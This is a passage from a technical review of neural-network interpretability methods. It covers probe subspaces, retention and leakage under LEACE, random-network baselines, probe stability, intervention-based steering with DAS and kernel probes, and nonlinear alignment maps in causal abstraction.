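A single summary of the principal angles between two subspaces can mislead. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines of these angles. In 4,096 dimensions, two random 16-dimensional subspaces have an average cosine of about 0.05. If they shared one direction exactly, the average would rise only to about 0.11, while the smallest angle would drop to zero. Reporting every angle avoids this problem.

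The angles also depend on the scale of the coordinates. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but multiplying the second coordinate by ten brings the lines through them to only 11 degrees apart. Two probes can therefore be compared only in the same coordinates, but researchers often standardise activations for one type of probe and not for another.

### Equally accurate probes with different subspaces

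Othello-GPT stores whether a disc is "mine" (m) and whose turn it is (t), each as 1 or −1, and an MLP probe can obtain the disc's colour from their product. Three formulas give the same answer for all four combinations:

mt = |m + t| − 1 = 1 − |m − t|

A probe that has learned the product is equally sensitive to both directions, and its matrix G is the identity. A probe that has learned the second formula uses only the direction (1, 1), and one that has learned the third uses only (1, −1). All three probes are perfectly accurate on these four points, but the subspaces of the second and third are 90 degrees apart. The data don't determine which formula an MLP learns, so the choice may depend on the random initialization.

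Linear probes can also disagree, for a different reason. Suppose that a concept shifts the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between the class means is Δ = (1, 0). The best linear probe has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a class. This gives a direction of (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from Δ. The second coordinate says nothing about the concept by itself, but subtracting it cancels much of the noise in the first. The distance between the classes rises from 1 standard deviation to 2.3.

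Δ is the direction in which the average activation moves when the concept changes, while w is the best direction for detecting the change. Calling both "the concept direction" hides this difference.

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, probed an image network trained to recognise individual gorillas in photographs. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine found nearly the same direction for sex in the later layers, and reached an AUC of 0.91 on gorillas absent from training. The direction given by the difference between the class means reached only 0.77.

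### Retention and leakage

A probe's accuracy shows how much information about the concept its own subspace contains, but not how much lies elsewhere. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) measure both in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. Retention is the accuracy of a new probe given only the part of each activation inside the concept subspace. Leakage is the accuracy of a new probe given only what remains after that part is removed. If a subspace contains the whole concept, its retention equals the accuracy on the full activation, and its leakage equals the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

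They tested this on BERT's activations for short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They used separate data to find the subspace, to train the new linear probes and to test them. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
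| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 |
| Covariance with the label | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 |
| Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 |
| Ideal subspace | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 |

The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both retained everything that a linear probe could read from the full activations. A new probe still identified gender 98.7% of the time after the logistic regression subspace was removed, but only 58.6% of the time after the LEACE subspace was removed, not far above the 53.5% for guessing.

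The difference between w and Δ explains most of this pattern. Linear discriminant analysis uses w, and deleting the component along w leaves a difference between the class means in other directions, which a new probe can use. The covariance method uses Δ for a two-class concept. Deleting the component along Δ makes the class means equal, so any linear probe fitted to the same data fails.

LEACE combines the two directions. For an activation x measured from the overall mean, and a concept with two classes, it removes

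Δ(w·x) / (w·Δ)

LEACE detects the concept with w and subtracts along Δ. Its retention in the table therefore matches that of linear discriminant analysis, and its leakage matches that of the covariance method.

LEACE suggests that one direction in BERT's activations contains nearly all the linearly decodable information about gender. Someone who looked only at the logistic probe might conclude that the same activations spread gender over many dimensions. The logistic probe's direction is good for detecting gender but is a poor choice of direction to delete.

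Conclusions about how two concepts relate also depend on the method. Naowarat and colleagues tested how well gender could still be predicted from BERT's activations after they deleted the profession subspace. With the logistic subspace, the error on gender was 0.8%, about the same as on the full activation. With LEACE's subspace, it rose to 15.1%. The first result suggests that BERT represents gender and profession separately, and the second suggests that the two representations overlap.

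Retaining high accuracy may mean very little if the network repeats a concept in many directions. On versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, 28 random directions retained 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full activation.

LEACE guarantees zero linear leakage only on the data used to fit it. On the speech model HuBERT, it found a subspace for speech sounds with 82.6% retention, but leakage on new data was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% for guessing. Speaker identity was harder to isolate. With 1,172 speakers in the fitting data, a 40-dimensional subspace had 60.9% retention and 39.7% leakage on new speakers. Using 500 of the 768 dimensions raised retention to 77.4% and cut leakage to 6.9%, but a subspace that large barely narrows down where the information is.

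All these scores come from linear probes. After gender was erased from word vectors along one direction, an MLP could still recover it almost perfectly, so leakage to nonlinear probes could be much higher than 58.6% here too.

### Accurate linear probes on random networks

A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain this using the theory of random features. Suppose that each feature ψ is a random nonlinear function of the input. For a large class of smooth properties z, some weights β make the weighted average over all possible random features equal to z:

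z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ_ω(x)]

Here ω stands for the random settings of one feature. A real layer has only d features, but averaging over them gives an estimate of z, whose squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d because the features are independent samples. A linear probe can represent these weights, so it can predict z accurately from a wide enough random layer, given enough data to find them. In effect, the random layer acts as a kernel, which makes the linear probe a kernel probe on the input.

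To separate this case from one in which the property dominates the activations, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the prediction. They fit a linear map from the properties z to the activation f(x) and compute

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

where W and μ are the fitted weights and intercept. The score is the share of the activations' total variance that the properties linearly explain. Suppose that 2 of an activation's 768 coordinates hold the properties and the other 766 hold unrelated values with the same variance. An ordinary linear probe scores 1, but the reverse score is 2/768, or about 0.003.

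They tested the two scores in a simulation by drawing points from a square, turning each point's two coordinates into 256 random cosine waves, and feeding these into a two-layer network. They trained some networks to report the original coordinates through a linear output and left others random. With 1,024 hidden units, the trained networks had a reverse R² of 0.9935 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.7841 without it, but an ordinary R² of 1.000 in both cases. For random networks, the ordinary R² was close to 1 at about 100 hidden units, while the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2.

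Weight decay probably has this effect because reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large output weights. Penalising those weights favours networks in which the property accounts for more of the variance. The reverse score depends on how the network was trained, even when the properties are perfectly decodable.

For pretrained networks, the results depended heavily on the images. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, an image network trained without labels, with random networks of the same design. SVG-World contains drawn scenes of four people and two animals, whose positions are the properties. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The other three datasets show simple objects that vary in properties such as position and size.

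| Images | Ordinary R²: pretrained | Ordinary R²: random | Reverse R²: pretrained | Reverse R²: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

On SVG-World and CelebA, pretraining raised both scores. On the three simpler datasets, random networks had higher reverse scores than pretrained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the images, where a few properties account for much of the variation in the pixels. A random network that roughly preserves the pixels keeps that structure. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels themselves had a reverse R² of 0.84, so a high reverse score doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

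A low reverse score also does not rule out that the network uses a property, because the score measures only how much of the representation the property occupies. Twelve positions can explain no more of the variance in the activations than the 12 leading directions do, which was 61% for DINOv3-B/16 on one style of SVG-World. The positions reached 35% of that maximum in DINOv3-B/16 and 5% in the random network. Larger versions of DINOv3 predicted the positions better, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variance in their activations. A network that represents thousands of properties should give each a small share, and it may still rely on all of them.

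The comparison with random networks is more useful for judging a probe. On 3D Shapes, a linear probe's R² of 0.96 is not evidence that pretraining helped, because a probe on a random network gets the same score. For object positions in SVG-World, the probe scored 0.91 on the pretrained network and 0.66 on the random one, which is evidence that pretraining made the positions easier to read. The size of this gap depends on how the probe is tuned. With a fixed ridge penalty, the score on the random network was only 0.33, because that network's features had less variance, so the penalty restricted the probe more.

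### Stability under resampling

A direction that describes the network shouldn't change much when the researcher leaves out some training examples. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this for several methods in *RAPTOR*. Their method, also called RAPTOR, is logistic regression with a penalty chosen on validation data. They compared it with xRFM, a kernel-based method from the family of recursive feature machines. Recursive feature machines fit a kernel probe, compute the matrix G from its gradients, use G to change how the kernel measures distance, and fit the probe again. The leading eigenvector of G can serve as a concept direction.

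Across six language models and six datasets, RAPTOR's accuracy at the best layer averaged 86.64%, compared with 86.37% for xRFM, a kernel method. Averaged over all layers, RAPTOR scored 81.85% and xRFM 81.88%. The kernel method's flexibility therefore barely improved accuracy on the concepts tested, which included sentiment, sarcasm and whether a statement about a city is true.

To test stability, Gao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the training and validation examples, refitted each method, and repeated this 20 times. They then averaged the absolute cosine between every pair of directions. RAPTOR was consistently more stable than xRFM across 18 combinations of model and dataset. Its median score, averaged over layers, was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression with a fixed penalty, so the penalty affects the direction as well as the accuracy.

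This comparison probably overstates what is known about kernel probes. Gao and colleagues measured xRFM's directions in standardised coordinates and the other methods' directions in the original ones. Rescaling changes angles, so some of the difference might come from the change of coordinates. They also compared each direction only with other directions from the same method, so the scores don't measure how far RAPTOR's direction lies from xRFM's.

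A leading eigenvector can also be unstable when the subspace isn't. A classical bound, which Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, applies to probes, limits the error in an estimated subspace. Up to a constant, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true k-dimensional subspaces is at most

‖Ĝ − G‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

where Ĝ is the estimate of G and λₖ is its k-th largest eigenvalue. Huang applies this to the second-moment matrix of the activations and tests it on artificial data, but the bound holds for any symmetric matrix, including the one from a probe's gradients. If a probe has learned the product of two features, the first two eigenvalues of G are equal. Any direction in their plane could then come out first, although the plane itself may be easy to estimate. Comparing only the leading directions would make such a probe look unreliable.

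High stability doesn't guarantee a good direction. The difference between class means was more stable than RAPTOR's direction when averaged over layers, but its accuracy at the best layer was about four percentage points lower. Any two of the reduced training sets also shared about 80% of their examples, so directions from completely new data would be less similar.

Stability also provides a baseline for comparing two networks. Nolting and colleagues compared the direction for sex before and after training their image network to recognise gorillas. The cosine between the two directions fell from about 0.95 (18 degrees) in the first layer to 0.25 (76 degrees) in the last, although the two networks had similar AUCs. A probe trained on one network still worked well on the other in most layers and failed mainly near the output. A falling cosine therefore doesn't always mean the network has reorganised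 the concept. Refitting the probe on different gorillas within the same network would show how much of the fall comes from sampling.

### Directions for something that accompanies the concept

A stable and accurate direction can still belong to a different concept from the one the probe was trained to detect. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with 148 types of object in photographs. For each type, such as horses, they trained a linear probe on ResNet-50's activations for 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images in which the probe wrongly detected a horse, and trained a second probe to separate these from ordinary images without horses. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse.

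On new images, the first kind of probe detected its object with 81% accuracy and the second kind with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine between their directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. The probe for "car" seemed to partly detect roads and vegetation, based on the images that strongly activated it.

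Some of the similarity probably comes from the method, because the two probes shared their 50 negative images and the researchers chose the false positives for their high scores on the first probe. This doesn't explain how a probe trained without horses recognised photographs of horses 74% of the time. It could only have done so through features that accompany horses. The ordinary probe had access to the same features, so much of its 81% may come from them too.

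This problem also affects retention and leakage. A subspace for roads would retain much of the information about cars, and deleting that subspace would reduce a probe's accuracy on cars. Telling roads and cars apart requires examples that contain one without the other, as with food and service in Klein's restaurant reviews.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have measured the principal angles between the subspaces that ridge, MLP, kernel and forest probes recover for the same concept. Hernandez and Andreas compared how many directions MLP and linear probes need, but not the angles between the two sets of directions. Naowarat and colleagues compared five methods, all linear. It is therefore unknown whether a nonlinear probe usually finds the same directions as a linear one, even for concepts on which the two are equally accurate.

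A study could answer this question with existing methods. It would fit all four probe families to the same standardised activations, tune each one, and read the subspaces of the ridge, MLP and kernel probes from G. It would then compare the angles between subspaces from different families with the angles between subspaces from one family fitted to different examples. If the MLP and ridge subspaces were 40 degrees apart, but the subspaces of two MLPs trained on separate halves of the data were also 40 degrees apart, the choice of family would have made no detectable difference.

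The study should include some concepts for which the answer is known. For plurality, ridge and a well-trained MLP should find similar directions. For the "country" property in BlueDot's puzzle network, ridge should return an almost arbitrary direction, while the gradients of an MLP or kernel probe should reveal the axis that "country" shares with "food". The study should also report retention and leakage for each subspace with both linear and nonlinear probes, because a subspace can contain everything a linear probe can use and still omit information that an MLP uses.

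Forests have no useful gradients, so they need a different procedure. A researcher could move the activation a fixed distance along a candidate direction, such as the weight vector of a ridge probe, measure how much the forest's prediction changes, and compare this with the change along random directions.

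## Intervention tests of the directions probes find

To test whether the rest of a network uses a direction that a probe has found, researchers change an activation along that direction, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The edits to Othello-GPT's board were tests of this kind. Principal angles and retention scores don't test this, because they only describe the activations.

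### Ways to edit an activation

Let v be a direction of length 1 and a an activation, so that v·a is the activation's coordinate along v. The simplest edit adds a multiple of v:

a′ = a + εv

If a language model uses v to store birth years, a positive ε should make it give later years. That result would show that the direction can influence the output. But a large ε may push the activation to values that no real input produces, where the network's behaviour reveals little about how it normally works.

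A researcher can instead delete the coordinate:

a′ = a − (v·a)v

If intervening on the direction a probe finds changes the output as expected, the network probably depends on that direction. If the output doesn't change, the network may not use the direction, or it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

An interchange takes the coordinate from another input. The researcher runs the network on a base input, such as the name of someone born in the 1920s, and on a source input, such as the name of someone born in the 1980s. The edited activation is

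a′ = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v

The new coordinate is one that a real input produces, and the edit gives an exact prediction that the model should now place the first person's birth in the 1980s.

### Why least squares can favour a useless direction

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used edits like these to study the penalty in a ridge probe. They explain its effect by looking at one principal component of the activations at a time. Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the probe's squared error splits into a separate problem for each component. Write zⱼ for example j's coordinate along one component and fⱼ for its target value, both with their means subtracted. The probe chooses the weight w that minimises

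Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼzⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n turns the sums into a variance σ² and a covariance:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

With no penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the label divided by its variance, so a component that hardly varies can get a large weight even if that covariance is small.

For example, suppose that the target has variance 1 and that two components are related to it.

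| Component | Variance | Covariance with the target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Each component adds 2w·cov − w²σ² to the probe's R². Without a penalty, the strong component adds 0.64 and the quiet one 0.01, for a total of 0.65. With the penalty, the total falls only to 0.64, but the probe's direction turns by about 86 degrees, from almost exactly along the quiet component to almost exactly along the strong one.

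Suppose that the network uses only the strong component. An interchange along the ridge direction transfers 99.9% of the difference between source and base on that component, while one along the least-squares direction transfers about 0.2%. With the least-squares direction, the output would hardly change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the property.

The quiet component's covariance could easily be noise. If the true covariance is zero, the sample covariance is typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. With 100 examples, that is 0.001, the value in the table. The covariance could also be real and appear in every new sample, even though the network never uses the component. Least squares amplifies the covariance in either case, but testing on new data can reveal the problem only if the covariance is noise.

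As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone. For a yes-or-no label, they then point along the difference between the class means. The penalty therefore turns the probe from the direction that best detects the concept towards the direction in which the average activation moves between the classes. The penalty doesn't simply favour high-variance components, because a component unrelated to the target gets no weight at any λ.

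### A small transformer and birth years in Llama-2

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a four-layer transformer with activations of 64 numbers, which Shai and colleagues had trained to predict sequences of three symbols. A hidden Markov model generates the sequences by moving at random between three hidden states, each of which tends to produce a different symbol. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities, called the belief state, determine the correct prediction for the next symbol, so Emneby and colleagues knew exactly what the network should output after they edited its belief state. They fitted the probes to every sequence of one to eight symbols, weighting each by its probability, so there was no sampling noise.

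The second network, Llama-2-7B, received 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", and the probes read the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. Earlier work had shown that edits along a linear direction could change the model's answers about birth years, so if edits along a probe's direction failed to change them, the problem was the probe. The output measure was the average decade implied by the model's probabilities for the next digit.

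They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns directions from interventions. DAS starts with a random direction. For many pairs of inputs, it performs an interchange along the direction, then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the output that the source's value implies. Unlike a probe, it is not trained to predict the target from the activations. To find several directions at once, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and interchanges some of the rotated coordinates. The belief state needs two directions because its three probabilities sum to 1.

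In the table, probe loss is the mean squared error of the predictions. Intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after an edit and the correct output. For the belief state, the angle is the larger of the two principal angles between planes.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
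| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both networks, the least-squares probe predicted best on the data used to fit it, but edits along its directions had almost no effect. On Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no edit. DAS had the lowest intervention loss on both networks, but its direction on Llama explained only about 31% of the variance in birth year, compared with 75% for the ridge probe and 93% for least squares.

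Even the good directions gave only partial control over Llama. If every edit moved the model's answer the same fraction of the way from its original decade to the source's, a loss of 7.1 would correspond to moving it 28% of the way, and DAS's 6.4 to 32%. The loss alone also can't rule out that the edits just damaged the model's information about the person. If the model then always answered with an average decade, the loss could plausibly fall by about half too.

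### Held-out data and rounding errors

Ordinary validation would have revealed that the least-squares probe on Llama was overfitting. When Emneby and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the prompts, its loss was 0.05 on those and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The least-squares probe's increase is about what ordinary overfitting produces when a probe fits 4,097 coefficients to 6,400 examples. On the small transformer, validation would not have revealed the problem. The least-squares probe had a lower held-out loss than the ridge probe (0.0004 versus 0.0049), but edits along the least-squares directions still had almost no effect.

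The small transformer is an extreme case, though, because one principal component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. That component dominates the direction of the weight vector but contributes almost nothing to the predictions, because its coordinate is so small. It may consist of rounding errors. Emneby and colleagues recorded the activations at a normalisation layer, which subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates. If they recorded that layer's output, one direction in it would be constant apart from rounding. Even a tiny regularisation penalty would remove the weight on such a component, so this result matters little for researchers who already use one.

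Llama's least-squares probe spread its weight over many components. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 are more than the 11 or so expected by chance, so a small share of the components do carry information about birth year. To check whether components that have no effect individually might work in combination, Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the 100 components that least squares weighted most. It found no direction that changed the output.

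The ridge probe put little weight on Llama's first principal component, which has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the probe's direction. So the probe's success also wasn't just a result of using the components that vary most.

### How the researchers chose the penalty

The ridge probe in the table had an advantage, because Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. As the penalty increased, probe loss rose steadily, while intervention loss fell and then rose. The researchers also used intervention results to choose Llama's layer 8.

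Selecting the best of a dozen probes doesn't explain the agreement with DAS. Emneby and colleagues fitted each probe only to predict the target, and in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given direction. Choosing the best of a dozen random directions would not have produced an angle of 26 degrees. The selection does limit how far the result applies in practice, because most researchers choose a penalty by its accuracy on held-out data, as Gao and colleagues did for RAPTOR, and Emneby and colleagues don't report how well a ridge probe chosen that way would steer.

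They recommend using intervention results to choose the penalty whenever the correct output after an edit is known. Their theory shows that least squares is prone to a particular failure, but it doesn't show that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses. It also covers only probes for continuous targets, while most probes use logistic regression to predict categories. The experiments include only one large language model.

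### Directions from nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe might find better directions for editing if the network's representation of the concept is curved or uses several directions. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) compared logistic and MLP probes on six personas, which are styles or roles that a prompt asks a model to adopt. The personas included using emoji, answering in Chinese, writing in capitals and refusing requests.

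They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and trained a logistic probe to tell prompts with the persona instruction from prompts without it. They then deleted the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and continued until the probes were close to guessing. The deleted directions together form the persona subspace. To edit the model, they split each activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and rescaled the first:

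a′ = a_outside + βa_inside

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. A larger value should strengthen the persona, and a smaller one should weaken it. The subspaces were extracted using 350 mathematics problems and tested on 150 others.

Replacing the logistic probe with a single-layer MLP on layer 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a similar range of control for nearly every persona. The exception was strengthening the Chinese persona, where the MLP did about 50% better. In the main comparison on the same layer, the logistic probe strengthened that persona by only 6.6%, which was not statistically significant, so a 50% improvement may be small in absolute terms.

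The method of editing the activations mattered more. On the same model, rescaling the logistic subspace for emoji could lower the persona score by 54% or raise it by 71%. Adding or subtracting the difference between the class means changed the score by only 17% and 30%. Malik and ElSherief attribute the larger effect to rescaling, which makes a bigger change when the persona is already strong, but it may also arise because their subspaces contain more than one direction.

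Both probes produced a linear subspace, and both edits rescaled it linearly. The comparison therefore tests whether an MLP probe finds better directions to edit, not whether a nonlinear edit would work better. Malik and ElSherief also found that nonlinear probes could still identify the persona from the part of the activation outside the subspace, so editing the subspace did not control all the information about the persona.

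### Steering with a kernel probe

The best evidence for a nonlinear probe comes from Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*. A later version is titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, and MIT News reported its publication in *Science* in February 2026. Beaglehole and colleagues used recursive feature machines, the kernel method that uses the probe's gradients to learn its own measure of distance. At each layer, they took the leading eigenvector of the gradient matrix as the concept direction and added a multiple of it to the activation at every token.

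In one test, Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to rewrite Python programs and steered the models towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. The kernel directions received the best ratings overall, followed by those from linear and logistic regression. The difference between class means did worse, and principal component analysis produced no valid translation. The researchers checked 15 of the top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran and passed at least five test cases.

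They also steered Llama between Isaac Newton, the physicist, and Cam Newton, the American football player. When they used the kernel direction for Cam, the model answered that Newton had played for the Carolina Panthers. When they used the linear regression direction, it answered that Newton had formulated the laws of motion and invented baseball. But for translation between human languages, all the methods worked about equally well.

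The kernel probe was better for steering, but not consistently better for detection. Using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it beat both linear and logistic regression on four of seven detection tasks. On the standard test for invented answers, it was right 91.6% of the time, against 92.0% for linear regression and 92.8% for logistic regression. On a test that applied the same directions to a different kind of text, it was right 82.0% of the time, against 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression.

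Beaglehole and colleagues tuned the strength of the edits, but how well a linear probe steers also depends heavily on its penalty, as the birth-year experiment shows. A fairer comparison would also choose the penalties for the linear and kernel probes by their steering results. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of the kernel probe's advantage comes from nonlinearity and how much from better regularisation.

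They find it surprising that directions which detect a concept can steer it at all. English and Chinese text are easy to tell apart, but a direction that separates them may not turn one into the other. They illustrate this with two elongated clusters that a flat cut separates perfectly, although the shift that would move one cluster onto the other is far from perpendicular to the cut.

Adding the same vector to every activation also leaves much of what a nonlinear probe can learn unused. In BlueDot's puzzle network, sentences that name a country lie in the middle of an axis, with the other sentences on both sides. A fixed vector can't move both sides towards the middle, but an edit that follows the probe's gradient at each activation could. The edits to Othello-GPT followed the MLP probe's gradient in this way, but neither Malik and ElSherief nor Beaglehole and colleagues tested such edits.

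### Alignment maps that can match any algorithm

Researchers can also make the edit itself nonlinear. They choose an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that turns an activation into a new list of coordinates. They interchange one or more of these coordinates, then apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. DAS is the special case in which φ is a rotation.

Such tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if interchanging a variable's coordinates always changes the network's output in the same way as interchanging the variable changes the algorithm's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchanges on which the two outputs agree.

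Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
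4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates.
5. The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports the second assumption for language models that process text from left to right. The third assumption can fail when a model has many more possible outputs than dimensions, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

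A simplified case with one variable at one layer shows why the result holds. Because every activation identifies its input, φ can work as a lookup table that stores the variable's value for that input in one coordinate and a unique serial number for the input in the others. The interchange replaces the base input's first coordinate with the source input's, so the source's value is combined with the base's serial number. If the two inputs have the same value, nothing changes, and the output is right because the network solves the task. If the values differ, the combination never occurs naturally, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The edit therefore gives the right output every time because the right outputs are built into the map.

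### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can learn such maps. In their first task, a small three-layer network received four vectors and had to decide whether the statement "the first two are equal" had the same truth value as "the last two are equal". The proposed algorithm computed the two equalities separately and then compared them. Interchange accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in all three layers with nonlinear maps. The choice of map family can therefore change the layer where a variable appears in intervention tests too. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored above 80%.

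In the second task, Pythia language models complete short texts that introduce two people and then say that one gives something to the other, stopping before the recipient's name. If Kristi gives something to Juana, the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and somewhat less accurately to fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

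The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, even before training began. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their scores followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

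Researchers therefore face the same choice as in the debate over control tasks. Linear maps alone may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but if researchers allow powerful nonlinear maps, a high score may come from the map rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names, much as a probe can memorise the tags of particular words. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A match that holds for unseen names in a trained network but fails in an untrained one would therefore still be informative.

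One could also defend the restriction to linear maps empirically. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The lack of examples is weak evidence, since most researchers have searched with linear tools. According to the same paper, neuroscientists also disagree about linear maps, which some find too permissive and others too restrictive.

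### Linear maps can mislead as well

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can connect two directions that the network itself never connects, so restricting an intervention test to linear maps doesn't make it reliable.

Suppose that one coordinate g records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (1), and another coordinate n determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. In English, the subject's gender has no effect on the verb, and the network behaves accordingly. But a researcher could use the invertible linear map

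φ(g, n) = (g, n − kg)

and interchange its first coordinate while keeping the second. Turning the result back into an activation gives

n′ = n_base + k(g_source − g_base)

If the base is masculine and the source is feminine, n rises by 2k. With a large enough k, the verb becomes plural. The connection between gender and the verb exists only in the map, but the test seems to show that the network chooses the verb by gender. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

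Maps like this have been found in real models. In Pythia-1b, with a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, interchanging the gender coordinate strongly changed the verb's grammatical number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

The second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99% of the time, and a hypothesis from an earlier benchmark was that it stores whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing this variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not found such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

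Researchers tested the map by moving activations to points across its two-dimensional space and recording the output. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answers changed along the other. In ordinary cases, where the verb agrees in number with the subject, the sentences already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms. Deleting the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. The network therefore seems not to need this subspace for addition, though later layers might have compensated for the loss.

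Makelov and colleagues described a related problem in 2024, in which an edit combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect on the output doesn't by itself make an edit misleading, because a genuine representation may lie partly along that direction. Sutter and colleagues answer that their cases differ because they combine two unrelated properties, and both directions may be active in normal use.

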